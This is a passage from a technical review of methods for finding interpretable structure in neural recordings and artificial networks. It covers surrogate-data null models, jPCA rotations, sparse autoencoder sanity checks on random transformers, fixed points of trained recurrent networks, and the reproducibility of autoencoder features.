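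With 1,000 image categories as labels, n′ is at most 999, but the last hidden layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 units. The theorem that each variable has its own neuron requires n′ to equal the number of units, so it doesn't apply to that layer.

Zhou and Klindt also broke the premises one at a time in a network with five neurons and five variables. The score is the correlation between neurons and their best-matching variables. All runs except the one in the second row used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

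| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |
| Neurons may have negative activity | 0.968 |
| Variables correlated at 0.5 | 0.968 |
| Log-normal variables | 0.668 |
| 10% of the variables' values change sign | 0.770 |
| 50% of the variables' values change sign | 0.049 |

Allowing negative activity made little difference in these simulations, so nonnegative activity may not be what aligns the axes. The sign of the variables matters far more. In the two-neuron example, the stimulus and decision are negative half the time, as in the last row, so this theorem gives no reason to expect a separate neuron for each.

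The theorems also imply that if two networks or brains have each recovered the same variables, the most interpretable units in one should have close counterparts in the other. Zhou and Klindt found this relationship in all 12 comparisons between four image models, and more weakly in language models. They also tested it on 110 neurons from the inferior temporal cortex of one macaque and 58 from that of another. The correlations between interpretability and the quality of the best match were positive but small, at 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant (p = 0.10 and 0.31). Larger recordings could show whether the relationship is real, but researchers would also have to control for recording quality, because noisy neurons will tend to score low on both measures.

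## Null models for population structure

K-means directions were more interpretable than single units even in networks with random weights, so a good interpretability score does not show that a network has learned anything. Similarly, any demixing method might find the same structure in data that share only simpler statistics with the recording. To test for this, researchers use a null model to generate artificial datasets, called surrogates, that keep chosen statistics of the recording and are otherwise as random as possible. They run the whole analysis on many surrogates and check how often the result is as strong as in the recording.

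### Waves from smooth data

Suppose 500 neurons each follow an independent random walk for 50 time steps, so that each neuron's rate goes up or down by a random amount at every step. The neurons share no signals, but PCA still finds large, smooth components. Once each neuron's mean is subtracted, the k-th component is close to a cosine wave with k half-cycles and explains about 6/(π²k²) of the variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Plotting the first component against the second gives an arch, because cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1, and an experimenter could easily mistake this arch for the trajectory of a neural computation.

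The waves appear because the data are smooth. Neighbouring time points have similar values, so slow waves are the most efficient way to describe the data, whatever process generated the data. Maxwell Shinn described these "phantom oscillations" in 2023, and Dyer and Kording discuss them in a commentary, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best* (2023). Oscillating components also appear when neurons carry the same brief signal at slightly different times. More generally, Dyer and Kording point out that datasets as different as a round cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and the outline of a dinosaur can have identical principal components.

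A plain shuffle doesn't protect against this error. Permuting the time points separately for each of the 500 neurons lowers the first component's share from 61% to about 4%. The original data then look highly significant, but only because firing rates change slowly, which was already known. Shuffling the conditions separately for each neuron has a similar fault, because it destroys the correlations between neurons. Any claim that relies on the activity having few dimensions will therefore pass the test.

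### Surrogates that keep the covariances

Gamaleldin Elsayed and John Cunningham published a stricter control in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2017. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, which used it on recordings from people with paralysis, gives the reason for the control: an experimenter can find many specific patterns by chance in data as complex as the firing rates of many neurons. A pattern is therefore surprising only if simpler features don't predict it.

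The method treats the trial-averaged recording as a tensor indexed by time, neuron and condition. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex*, a study of activity after a sound ends, sets out the calculation:

1. Subtract a mean tensor, so that the remaining activity averages zero at each time, for each neuron and for each condition.
2. Compute a covariance matrix for each axis by summing over the other two. For times i and j, with z for the centred activity, this is Σₙ Σ꜀ z(i, n, c)z(j, n, c).
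3. Among all probability distributions whose average means and covariances match these, choose the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most random.
4. Draw surrogates from it and repeat the analysis on each.

The most random distribution with given means and covariances is Gaussian. Each covariance matrix has its own principal patterns. For every combination of the i-th time pattern, the j-th neuron pattern and the k-th condition pattern, the surrogate receives an independent random amount with variance

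1/(αᵢ + βⱼ + γₖ)

where the constants α, β and γ take whatever values reproduce the three covariance matrices.

A small example shows what this keeps and scrambles. Suppose a recording has two patterns across neurons and two time courses, all conditions contribute equally, and pattern A always follows time course 1 while pattern B always follows time course 2. The table gives the variance for each combination of pattern and time course.

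| | Recording, time course 1 | Recording, time course 2 | Surrogates, time course 1 | Surrogates, time course 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron pattern A | 54 | 0 | 45 | 9 | 54 |
| Neuron pattern B | 0 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The surrogates preserve the strength of every neuron pattern and every time course, but not which pattern goes with which time course. They therefore provide a null model for testing whether two groups of neurons each have their own timing.

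Researchers can also preserve fewer covariances. The auditory study used three kinds of surrogate, which preserved the covariance across time alone, across time and neural dimensions, or across all three axes. Comparing the three indicates which simple feature accounts for a result.

Elsayed and Cunningham tested two published findings. One was that a few readout axes in prefrontal cortex separate the stimulus from the decision while a monkey holds a stimulus in memory. Surrogate data that kept all three covariances but were otherwise random gave readouts of similar quality, so this finding is largely an expected by-product of the population's smoothness, tuning and correlations. A downstream cell could still use the readouts, but they are not evidence that prefrontal cortex has arranged its activity specially to separate the stimulus from the decision.

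The other finding was that activity in motor cortex rotates during reaching. Here the recordings beat even the surrogates that kept all three covariances.

### Rotations in motor cortex

Mark Churchland and colleagues reported the rotations in 2012, using a method called jPCA. It subtracts the average over conditions at each time, reduces the activity to six principal components z, and fits the equation

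dz/dt = Mz

where M is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −M. The squared length of z then changes at the rate 2zᵀMz, which is always zero, so the fitted model can rotate the activity but never stretch or shrink it. The R² of the fit measures how rotational the data are. Many researchers took the result as a sign that motor cortex generates movement patterns through its own internal connections, with little help from outside.

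According to Dyer and Kording, a 2019 critique by Mikhail Lebedev and colleagues showed that jPCA finds rotational dynamics even where none exist. This could happen when one group of neurons follows cos ωt and another follows sin ωt, a quarter of a cycle later, because their joint activity traces a circle whatever caused the delay.

The Elsayed–Cunningham test addresses part of this objection, because the motor cortex recordings rotated more than smooth surrogates, which also contain chance rotations. It does not show where the rotations come from. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* (Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues, 2021) examines that question using artificial networks trained to control a simulated arm with six muscles. The networks received the arm's joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity after a delay of 50 milliseconds. In the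 posture task, they had to bring the arm back after a push, and in the reaching task, they had to move it to a target. Some networks had no recurrent connections, so any change in their activity over time had to come from their inputs.

The researchers ran jPCA on activity from these networks and on neural activity from monkeys doing a similar posture task, and compared each fit with fits to surrogate data that kept the covariances. They also fitted a version with no restriction on the dynamics matrix M.

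| Data | R² for rotations only | R² for any linear dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, posture | 0.55 (p = 0.001) | 0.83 (p < 0.001) |
| Network without recurrence, posture | 0.43 (p = 0.02) | 0.54 (p = 0.3) |
| Recurrent network, reaching | 0.70 (p < 0.001) | 0.83 (p < 0.001) |
| Network without recurrence, reaching | 0.46 (p = 0.01) | 0.56 (p = 0.15) |
| Monkey motor cortex, posture | 0.41 (p < 0.001) | 0.50 (p < 0.001) |
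| Monkey somatosensory and parietal cortex, posture | 0.49 (p < 0.001) | 0.56 (p < 0.001) |

Rotations were stronger than the null model predicts even in networks that could not generate them internally. They come from the arm's movement, because joint velocity changes before joint angle during a reach or a correction. Population activity that only reflects these two variables will therefore rotate. When Kalidindi and colleagues had the networks track a target moving at constant speed, which disrupts this timing, the rotations largely disappeared.

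The last column might help tell the two cases apart. Among the networks, only those with recurrent connections beat the null for unrestricted dynamics, and the monkey data beat it too. But this evidence comes from a handful of simulations, and somatosensory cortex, which receives feedback from the arm, also beats the null.

This has narrowed the dispute. Rotations are not trivial, since muscle activity in the same experiments didn't show them and other groups have failed to find them in the supplementary motor area during reaching. But they aren't proof that motor cortex is a self-contained pattern generator. Feedback from the arm can't explain the complex activity that appears in motor cortex 100–150 milliseconds before a movement starts, although inputs from other brain areas could.

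### Transformers with random weights

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a natural null model, the same language model before training. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* made this comparison with Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained an SAE on each of several layers, with 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions and 32 latents active at a time. They did this for the trained model, the model at initialisation, and versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

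To score each latent, a language model described it from examples, and a model then used that description to judge which words in new examples activated the latent. In the largest of the models studied, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped. They differed more in small models, consistent with an earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

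A random network can give interpretable latents because the text is already structured. Each word enters the network as the same vector every time, and most words are rare, so the input is already a sparse mixture. Random layers largely preserve that structure. In a further control, every occurrence of a word received a fresh random vector, and interpretability fell nearly to chance, which confirmed the role of the input. This control resembles the plain shuffle of a neural recording, since it destroys the simple structure along with everything else, and a trained model easily outperforms it. The random transformer is closer to a surrogate that keeps the covariances.

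The scores did not reflect a real difference between the latents of the trained and randomised models. The researchers measured how widely each latent's activation spread over different words. In the trained model the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models it stayed low, so most latents responded to one word or a few.

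Other tests distinguish trained from untrained models better. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of SAE benchmarks, compared the trained and untrained versions of a Pythia model with one billion parameters. SAEs from the trained model did better on most tests, especially on detecting labelled concepts with a few latents, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. SAEs from the untrained model scored higher on one test, which measures how far removing latents disrupts the classifier for one concept without disrupting the others. Classifiers trained on the untrained model's raw activity were 84% accurate, compared with 94% for the trained model. Much of what these classifiers detect is therefore available from the text without learned computation.

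### Random dictionaries

A different control leaves the language model unchanged and limits what the autoencoder can learn. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compares ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. One has its decoder frozen at random directions, and another has its encoder frozen at random values. The third, called soft-frozen, can learn its decoder directions only within a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The SAEs had 73,728 latents and took activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B as input.

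| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, 160 active latents | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing, 160 or more active latents | 0.72–0.74 | Up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 at 160 |

The causal editing test swaps latents between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", and checks whether the model changes the country it names while leaving other facts about the city intact. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. When a classifier could use only the best latent for a concept, the frozen decoder and the trained SAE both scored 0.70, where guessing gives 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance.

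They conclude that current benchmarks can't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, but the close match comes mostly from the soft-frozen version, which is far from random. It lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random start (a cosine of 0.8). Gemma's activity has 2,304 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09 with any given feature. Turning that best latent 37 degrees toward the feature brings it from 85 degrees away to 48 and raises the cosine to 0.67, so the dictionary can learn a great deal. The result shows that a dictionary can score well on the benchmarks despite large errors in direction, which is a narrower finding than random directions doing as well as learned ones.

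Freezing the decoder better isolates the effect of the directions, but the encoder still learns when each latent should activate, and descriptions of latents are based on those activations. When the encoder was frozen instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, four kinds of SAE all explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't establish that a dictionary is right, as the uniqueness theorems would suggest, but the failure depends heavily on the type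 of autoencoder.

### Controlling false discoveries

Searching an SAE for latents related to a concept can produce many false positives. If 32,000 latents are unrelated to the concept and each has a 1% chance of passing a test, about 320 will pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, which give every latent its own null. A knockoff is a fake copy that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but carries no further information about the label.

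Enkhbayar used 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and the 512 latents with the highest average activation from an SAE for the Pythia model with 70 million parameters. A classifier received all 512 latents and their 512 knockoffs. Each latent's score W is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight. For a latent that adds nothing, W is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates the number of false positives. The method picks the lowest threshold τ for which

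(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −τ) / (number of latents with W ≥ τ) ≤ 0.1

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it. At most 11 latents can have scored below −0.158, since 12 would have put the ratio above 0.1.

The guarantee is weaker than the paper suggests. It limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions to 10%, not the share among these 129 latents. It also requires a correct model of how the latents vary together. Enkhbayar used a Gaussian, although SAE latents are never negative and are usually zero.

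The paper also describes the other 75% of latents as noise or spurious correlations, which doesn't follow. A latent for dates or place names may be a good feature that has nothing to do with sentiment. Feature splitting can also lead the method to reject both latents in a pair that carries the same information, because neither adds anything once the classifier has the other.

### Choosing what the null should keep

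A null model that preserves too few features of the data makes trivial findings look significant, but one that preserves too many can hide real structure. PCA is an extreme case because the variance its components explain depends only on the covariance between neurons. Surrogates that preserve this covariance will give almost the same result as the recording, so a test against them could not detect low-dimensional structure even if the activity were confined to three dimensions.

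The right null model depends on the claim. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* used a weaker null than the full Elsayed–Cunningham test, with surrogates that preserved only the number of dimensions and the smoothness over time. Monkeys decided whether holding their gaze for several seconds was worth the juice on offer. The axes for offer size, choice and expected reward were more sensitive, specific and stable than the surrogates predicted. This supports the claim that the population carries stable signals for each variable, but does not rule out that the tuning of individual neurons is enough to produce them.

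To test whether two axes are separate, the same study reversed the usual null hypothesis. An ordinary test assumes that the axes are unrelated and looks for a correlation, so noisy data favour the conclusion that they are separate. The study instead assumed that the two axes were identical apart from noise, and found that the measured correlations were too low to fit this assumption.

Sparse component analysis and ICA need a different null, because the Elsayed–Cunningham surrogates are Gaussian. Firing rates are nonnegative and often skewed, so a method that looks for sparse or non-Gaussian components will tend to score higher on a recording than on its surrogates, even if the recording contains no separate processes. A fairer null would also preserve the distribution of each neuron's rates.

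An effect can also be significant but small. In the tracking task, rotations had largely disappeared and explained only 13% of the variance in how the network's activity changed, but Kalidindi and colleagues still found them significant. They also found the test unreliable with fewer than 30 signals, so they could not apply it to the six muscles.

For SAEs, the results on random transformers suggest an intermediate null that preserves only the identity of the current word. A latent whose activation can be predicted from that word alone may be accurate and easy to describe, but it is little evidence of what the model has learned. Latents that respond differently to the same word in different contexts would pass this test, but a random transformer also mixes in some context, so we would still need to compare them with latents from an untrained model.

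## Decomposing trained recurrent networks

A null model can show that a component is unlikely to come from simpler statistics, but not that the population uses the component to compute anything. Researchers rarely know a brain's connections and inputs well enough to check. In an artificial network, they know every weight and input and can rerun any trial. Nobody designed the solution a trained network learns, so researchers still have to discover how it works. They can then compare that mechanism with what a demixing method finds.

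Most of these tests use recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another, so that activity keeps changing after an input arrives. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, describe such a network with an equation that, without its noise term, is

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(Wh + Vu + b)

Here h is the activity of the units, u is the input, W and V are the recurrent and input weights, b is a vector of constants, and τ sets how fast the activity changes. Each unit applies the activation function σ, such as tanh, to its total input.

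### Fixed points and linearization

For a constant input, a fixed point is a pattern of activity at which dh/dt is zero, so the network stays there. Researchers find fixed points by searching numerically for patterns that barely change. Close to a fixed point, a small deviation x follows a linear equation, which *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* derives by a Taylor expansion:

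τ dx/dt = (−I + DW)x

The diagonal matrix D holds each unit's gain, which is the slope of σ at the unit's current input. The eigenvalues of −I + DW determine how a small change in the network's state evolves. The change decays along eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues, grows along those with positive eigenvalues, and persists along those with an eigenvalue of zero, which the network can therefore use as memory.

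The gains also let a network do different things with the same weights. The slope of tanh is 1 at an input of zero but only 0.07 at an input of 2. A context signal that moves a unit's input from 0 to 2 therefore makes it almost unresponsive to other units, which changes DW although W stays the same.

### How one network ignores an input

Mante and colleagues trained a network on a version of the task they had given monkeys, in which a cue determined whether motion or colour was relevant. Every unit received a noisy motion signal, a noisy colour signal and two context signals. They required only that a weighted sum of the units be +1 or −1 at the end of the trial, according to the relevant signal.

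The network's activity resembled the prefrontal recordings. It moved gradually along a choice axis as evidence accumulated, and both the relevant and the irrelevant input pushed it away from that axis. The axes stayed almost the same in both contexts. The network's input signals lasted until the input stopped, but those in the monkeys faded or, in Aoi and colleagues' later analysis, rotated into other directions.

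With the sensory inputs switched off, the network had a line of fixed points in each context. Activity could stay anywhere along the line, but a push in any other direction died away. The two ends of each line were stable points, one for each choice.

Mante and colleagues then started the network at a fixed point and gave it a one-millisecond pulse of motion or colour. Both kinds of pulse moved the activity some way along the line in both contexts. The recurrent connections then increased the movement if the input was relevant and reversed it if irrelevant.

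A made-up system with three variables does the same. Let x₁ be the position along the line, and let x₂ and x₃ be the activity that motion and colour evoke in two other directions. A motion pulse adds (1, 1, 0) and a colour pulse adds (1, 0, 1). In the motion context, with time measured in units of τ, let

dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₃

dx₂/dt = −x₂

dx₃/dt = −x₃

After a motion pulse, x₂ decays from 1 to 0 and adds 1 to x₁, so x₁ ends at 2. After a colour pulse, x₃ decays and subtracts 1 from x₁, so x₁ returns to 0. Reversing the signs in the first equation gives the colour context, where the two outcomes are swapped.

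The final position always equals the value of x₁ + x₂ − x₃ just after the pulse. Mante and colleagues call the weights of this sum, here (1, 1, −1), the selection vector. In their network, the selection vector changed direction with the context, while the line kept nearly the same direction. The line points along the right eigenvector with eigenvalue zero, and the selection vector is the left eigenvector with the same eigenvalue.

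The line and the selection vector are also the loading and the readout axis of a single component. The loading (1, 0, 0) describes how a stored decision appears in the activity, and the readout (1, 1, −1) predicts which decision the current activity will settle into. Targeted regression estimates loadings, so it can find the line but not the selection vector. Mante and colleagues needed the network's weights to find the selection vector.

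### Checking regression axes against the weights

Mante and colleagues also used the network to test targeted dimensionality reduction. They estimated the regression vectors from the network's activity and compared them with directions calculated from its weights.

| Regression vector | Closest direction in the network |
|---|---|
| Choice | The line of fixed points, in both contexts |
| Motion or colour, when irrelevant | The weights of that input |
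| Motion or colour, when relevant | The line of fixed points |
| Context | The difference between the weights of the two context inputs |

The three-variable system shows why relevance matters. In the colour context, a steady motion input evokes activity along the input's direction, (1, 1, 0). In the motion context, the same input also accumulates along the line, and after five time constants the activity is proportional to about (9, 1, 0). A regression on motion in that context mostly picks up the decision that the motion caused.

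Making the motion axis perpendicular to choice removes the first entry and gives (0, 1, 0) in both contexts. This explains how the method can return stable axes, but the axis lacks the part of the input that lies along the line. In the trained network, the real input lay mostly in the plane of the choice and motion axes. The regression therefore found the right plane, but making the axes perpendicular hid the overlap between input and choice. If the brain works like this network, experimenters could better estimate an input's true direction from trials on which that input is irrelevant.

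That proviso is hard to check, since different training produces different dynamics. Mante and colleagues trained one variant to report the accumulated evidence throughout the trial, with a built-in urgency to decide. It had a single stable point in each context, which corresponded to one of the choices. Another variant, trained on strong signals without noise, had a saddle point, from which activity moved quickly towards one choice or the other. Neither had a true line of fixed points, yet both selected inputs in the same way as the original. The selection mechanism is therefore a more robust finding than the line of fixed points, at least among networks of this design.

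### Many tasks in one network

Training a network on many tasks can show whether its components are reusable. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained a single network on 20 related tasks and found that its representations formed clusters, which supported the reuse of parts across tasks. Driscoll and colleagues asked what those parts compute, using networks that learned up to 15 tasks. Each network received a signal to withhold or give a response, two stimuli that each indicated a direction on a circle, and a signal that identified the task.

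In the simplest memory task, a network receives a direction as input, stores it and then reports it. During the memory period, the fixed points of a 256-unit network formed a ring, and the position on the ring stored the direction. The ring was perpendicular to the output weights, so the memory didn't affect the output. When the signal to withhold the response ended, the ring rotated towards the output weights and the network responded.

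To check that this was one ring and not two, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input in small steps from its memory-period value to its response-period value. At every step they found a ring of fixed points, and it moved smoothly between the two positions. The intermediate inputs never occur in the task, so this test requires a model that can be run on inputs the researcher chooses.

They then trained a network on this task together with a version in which the correct response is the opposite direction. Both tasks used the same ring, but the network reached different places on it. While the stimulus was on, there were two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them, and switching tasks moved the unstable point to the other side of the activity. The equation

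dx/dt = −(x + 1)(x − a)(x − 1)

has the same arrangement, with stable points at −1 and +1 and an unstable point at a. Activity that starts at 0 goes to +1 if a is −0.2 and to −1 if a is 0.2. A small change in one fixed point can therefore reverse the response.

Driscoll and colleagues use the term "dynamical motifs" for such reusable dynamics, which include rings, decision boundaries and rotations. Networks almost ten times larger, trained without noise, also shared motifs, which suggests that networks don't share them only to save units. The exact arrangement of fixed points varied between networks.

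Tafazoli and colleagues found something similar in monkeys, whose brains represented task information in the same subspaces across three related tasks. This is consistent with shared motifs, but two tasks can use the same subspace with different dynamics, and recordings alone do not reveal the fixed points.

### Clusters and the activation function

For the 15-task networks, Driscoll and colleagues measured how much each unit's activity varied across stimuli in each period of each task, then grouped units with similar profiles. When the activation function allowed only positive activity, clusters of units implemented the motifs, and removing a cluster impaired particular parts of the network's performance. Driscoll and colleagues describe the modular organisation as independent of the activation function, but single units may not reveal it. According to Zimnik and colleagues, tanh units,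 whose activity can be negative, tend to take part in many computations at once.

A plausible reason is the energy argument described earlier, that a penalty on squared activity discourages mixing only in units whose activity can't be negative. Driscoll and colleagues used such a penalty during training. But allowing negative activity made little difference in Zhou and Klindt's simulations, although their network was much smaller and did a simpler task.

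This makes tanh networks the more useful test for demixing. A researcher can find visible clusters by sorting the units, as Driscoll and colleagues did, but if the units are mixed, as neurons in frontal cortex often are, the components exist only at the population level.

### Sparse factors in a mixed network

Zimnik and colleagues applied sparse component analysis (SCA) to a tanh network with 128 units and the same 15 tasks. They requested 25 factors, kept the default penalties, and sorted the results by hand.

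| Factors | Activity | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Follow the direction of the stimuli | Stimulus |
| 5–16 | Follow the direction of the eventual response | Decision |
| 17 | Changes suddenly at the cue to respond, in the same way for every direction | Trigger |
| 18 | Does the same in the six tasks without a separate cue | Trigger |

The decision factors behaved as their label suggests in several tasks. In the two memory tasks, they took opposite values for the same stimulus, because the tasks required opposite responses. When the network had to compare two stimuli, the decision factors became strong only after the second stimulus. PCA also isolated something like the trigger, but its first two components mixed stimulus with decision.

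The variety of tasks probably helped SCA separate stimulus from decision. In some tasks the stimulus stays on until the response, but in the memory tasks it disappears long before the network responds.

Zimnik and colleagues call the strategy putative, and they do not report comparing these factors with the network's fixed points. The main support is indirect. In the networks of Driscoll and colleagues, a ring turns towards the output when the response period begins, and a trigger factor could cause this kind of event. But those detailed analyses used networks with positive units, and a tanh network may solve the tasks differently.

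A direct check would need only the weights. If decision factors hold a response back until the trigger arrives, their loadings should be nearly perpendicular to the output weights. If the stimulus factors represent input, their loadings should overlap with the input weights. Neither result would prove that the network uses this strategy, but the absence of either would count strongly against it.

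Zimnik and colleagues worried that SCA's preference for sparse factors might turn an oscillation into a chain of factors that are each active once. To check, they applied SCA to a network known to solve its task with oscillations, and it recovered the oscillating signals. On motor cortex recordings, SCA found strong oscillations in one monkey and much weaker ones in another, and this check makes it more likely that the difference is real.

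### Tensor components and a six-parameter model

*Spiking Neural Network Models of Interaural Time Difference Extraction* (Ghosh, Habashy and colleagues, 2025) describes an open project in which anyone could work on the same simulated network. The network has to locate a sound from the phase difference between the tones reaching the two ears. Its input neurons fire random spikes at rates that follow the tones, its hidden units also communicate in spikes, and each output unit stands for a range of phase differences.

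One contributor smoothed the spikes of 30 hidden units and applied tensor component analysis (TCA) with nonnegative weights. A single component fitted to activity during training captured a group of units that were more active for positive phase differences. Six components fitted to a trained network each had a wave-like time course and a strength that depended on the phase difference. One was active almost only when the difference was negative, and another almost only when it was positive.

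This shows that some hidden units respond selectively, but it reveals little about how the network computes the answer. The wave-like time courses probably come from the tone itself. The researchers also trained several networks and compared their components, but they describe that analysis as preliminary.

Another contributor analysed the weights and tuning curves of a network with eight hidden units, and learned much more. Each hidden unit fired at a high rate except near one phase difference. Neurons in the auditory system do the reverse, firing most at a preferred difference. The weights from hidden to output units were equally regular, with broad excitation and narrow inhibition. A model with six parameters closely reproduced the behaviour of the network, which has 1,696 weights (the paper's figure of 896 counts the input from only one ear).

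Nonnegative TCA is poorly suited to finding such a code because it builds activity by adding components. It therefore describes where units fire, and a unit that is silent in only one narrow range will belong to several components. The analyses used networks of different sizes, so the results can't be matched unit by unit.

The weight analysis also exposed a flaw in the design. The researchers had hoped to learn how networks use spike timing, but the input spikes were random and only one spiking layer followed them, so precise timing carried no usable information. Ghosh and colleagues say they noticed this late and that the project did not lead to strong conclusions about how animals locate sound.

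### The microprocessor test

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to a system that people understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They simulated the chip running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, so they knew the state of every transistor at every moment.

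Removing certain transistors stopped one game but not the others. Each of these transistors performs a tiny logical step that one game happens to need, so it would be easy but wrong to conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. The activity of some transistors was tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel, although their function has no direct connection with brightness. Nonnegative matrix factorization recovered the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but identifying them explains almost nothing about how the chip runs a program.

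One reply is that a chip is an unfair test. Engineers give each transistor a fixed job, whereas learning tends to spread a signal over many units, as demixing methods assume. This reply is fairly convincing for the single-transistor experiments but less so for the factorization, which found real signals that weren't informative.

Another reply is that the analyses had no good hypotheses to test. If a researcher labelled each moment with the contents of the chip's registers, the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on, regression would find the transistors that store them. But to choose those labels, the researcher must already know that registers exist, which is the kind of fact the analysis is meant to discover. Mante and colleagues could label motion, colour and choice because they had designed the task, but they had no label for the selection vector.

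The trained networks suggest a narrower version of the doubt, that the components of activity are a good guide to which variables a network represents but reveal little about how it transforms them. Regression and SCA found variables that make sense, and in Mante's network the weights confirmed much of what regression found. But the explanations of how the networks worked came from the fixed points, the weights and experiments on the running network.

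Neuroscientists can try to fill this gap by fitting dynamical models to recordings, but the answer may not be unique. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues fitted two linear models to the monkeys' responses, one in which the recurrent dynamics change with context and one in which the inputs do, and the two performed equally well.

In principle, a brief pulse of motion could distinguish these two linear models. If context changes only the recurrent dynamics, the activity just after the pulse will be the same in both contexts and diverge later. If context changes the input, the activity will differ from the start. In practice, the difference could be hard to see, because the pulse takes time to reach prefrontal cortex and arrives blurred, and the change in the input may be subtle.

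## Reproducibility and intervention as tests of a component

A component can fit a recording and outperform a null model but still reflect an arbitrary choice of axes. Researchers can test it further by refitting the method to see whether the component reappears, and by changing the component's activity to see whether behaviour changes as predicted.

### Do the same features come back?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and varied only the random starting weights. Because two SAEs list their latents in different orders, the researchers paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings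 gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

By this measure, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of their latents on a layer of the small language model Pythia-160M. On Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,072 latents each shared 30%. Even across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the others. Some of these latents had clear and accurate descriptions, so a single SAE misses features that people could interpret.

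The cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since it allows two directions to be 46 degrees apart, but it is far above chance. In Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction among 32,768 random ones has a cosine of about 0.15.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and, for every latent in one run, counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between. In the paper's table, stable latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable ones in at most 5%.

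| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 3.8% |

Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU autoencoders more stable than TopK. Both teams found that TopK became less stable as it used more active latents, even though reconstruction improved.

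A feature can be stable without being right. PCA returns the same mixed components every time, and in the two-neuron example an SAE with four hidden units could give each condition its own unit on every run. But stability distinguishes trained from untrained networks, which interpretability scores did poorly. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had accurate descriptions.

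### Stable subspaces with unstable axes

Suppose a feature's values fill a plane. One SAE places three latents in the plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another places them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly from the two nearest latents, and if the points are spread evenly, both have the same average sparsity penalty. But each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest one in the other set, a cosine of 0.5, so none counts as reproduced under the 0.7 rule. Both sets span the same plane, so this is the rotation ambiguity again, confined to that plane.

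Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 80 with unrelated directions and 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents also spanned a smaller space than the stable ones. Their effective dimension was 59–65% of the total, compared with 80–81% for the stable latents. The main directions of this space in one run described the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as those runs' own directions did. This evidence is limited because the space still has more than 450 of the 768 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size captures about 60% of any direction's squared length. The researchers say that basis ambiguity may not explain every unstable latent.

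Unstable latents activated less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words (39%, compared with 11%). To allow for the difference in activation frequency, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, but removing the stable ones still changed the model's predictions much more.

### More data, other data and better encoders

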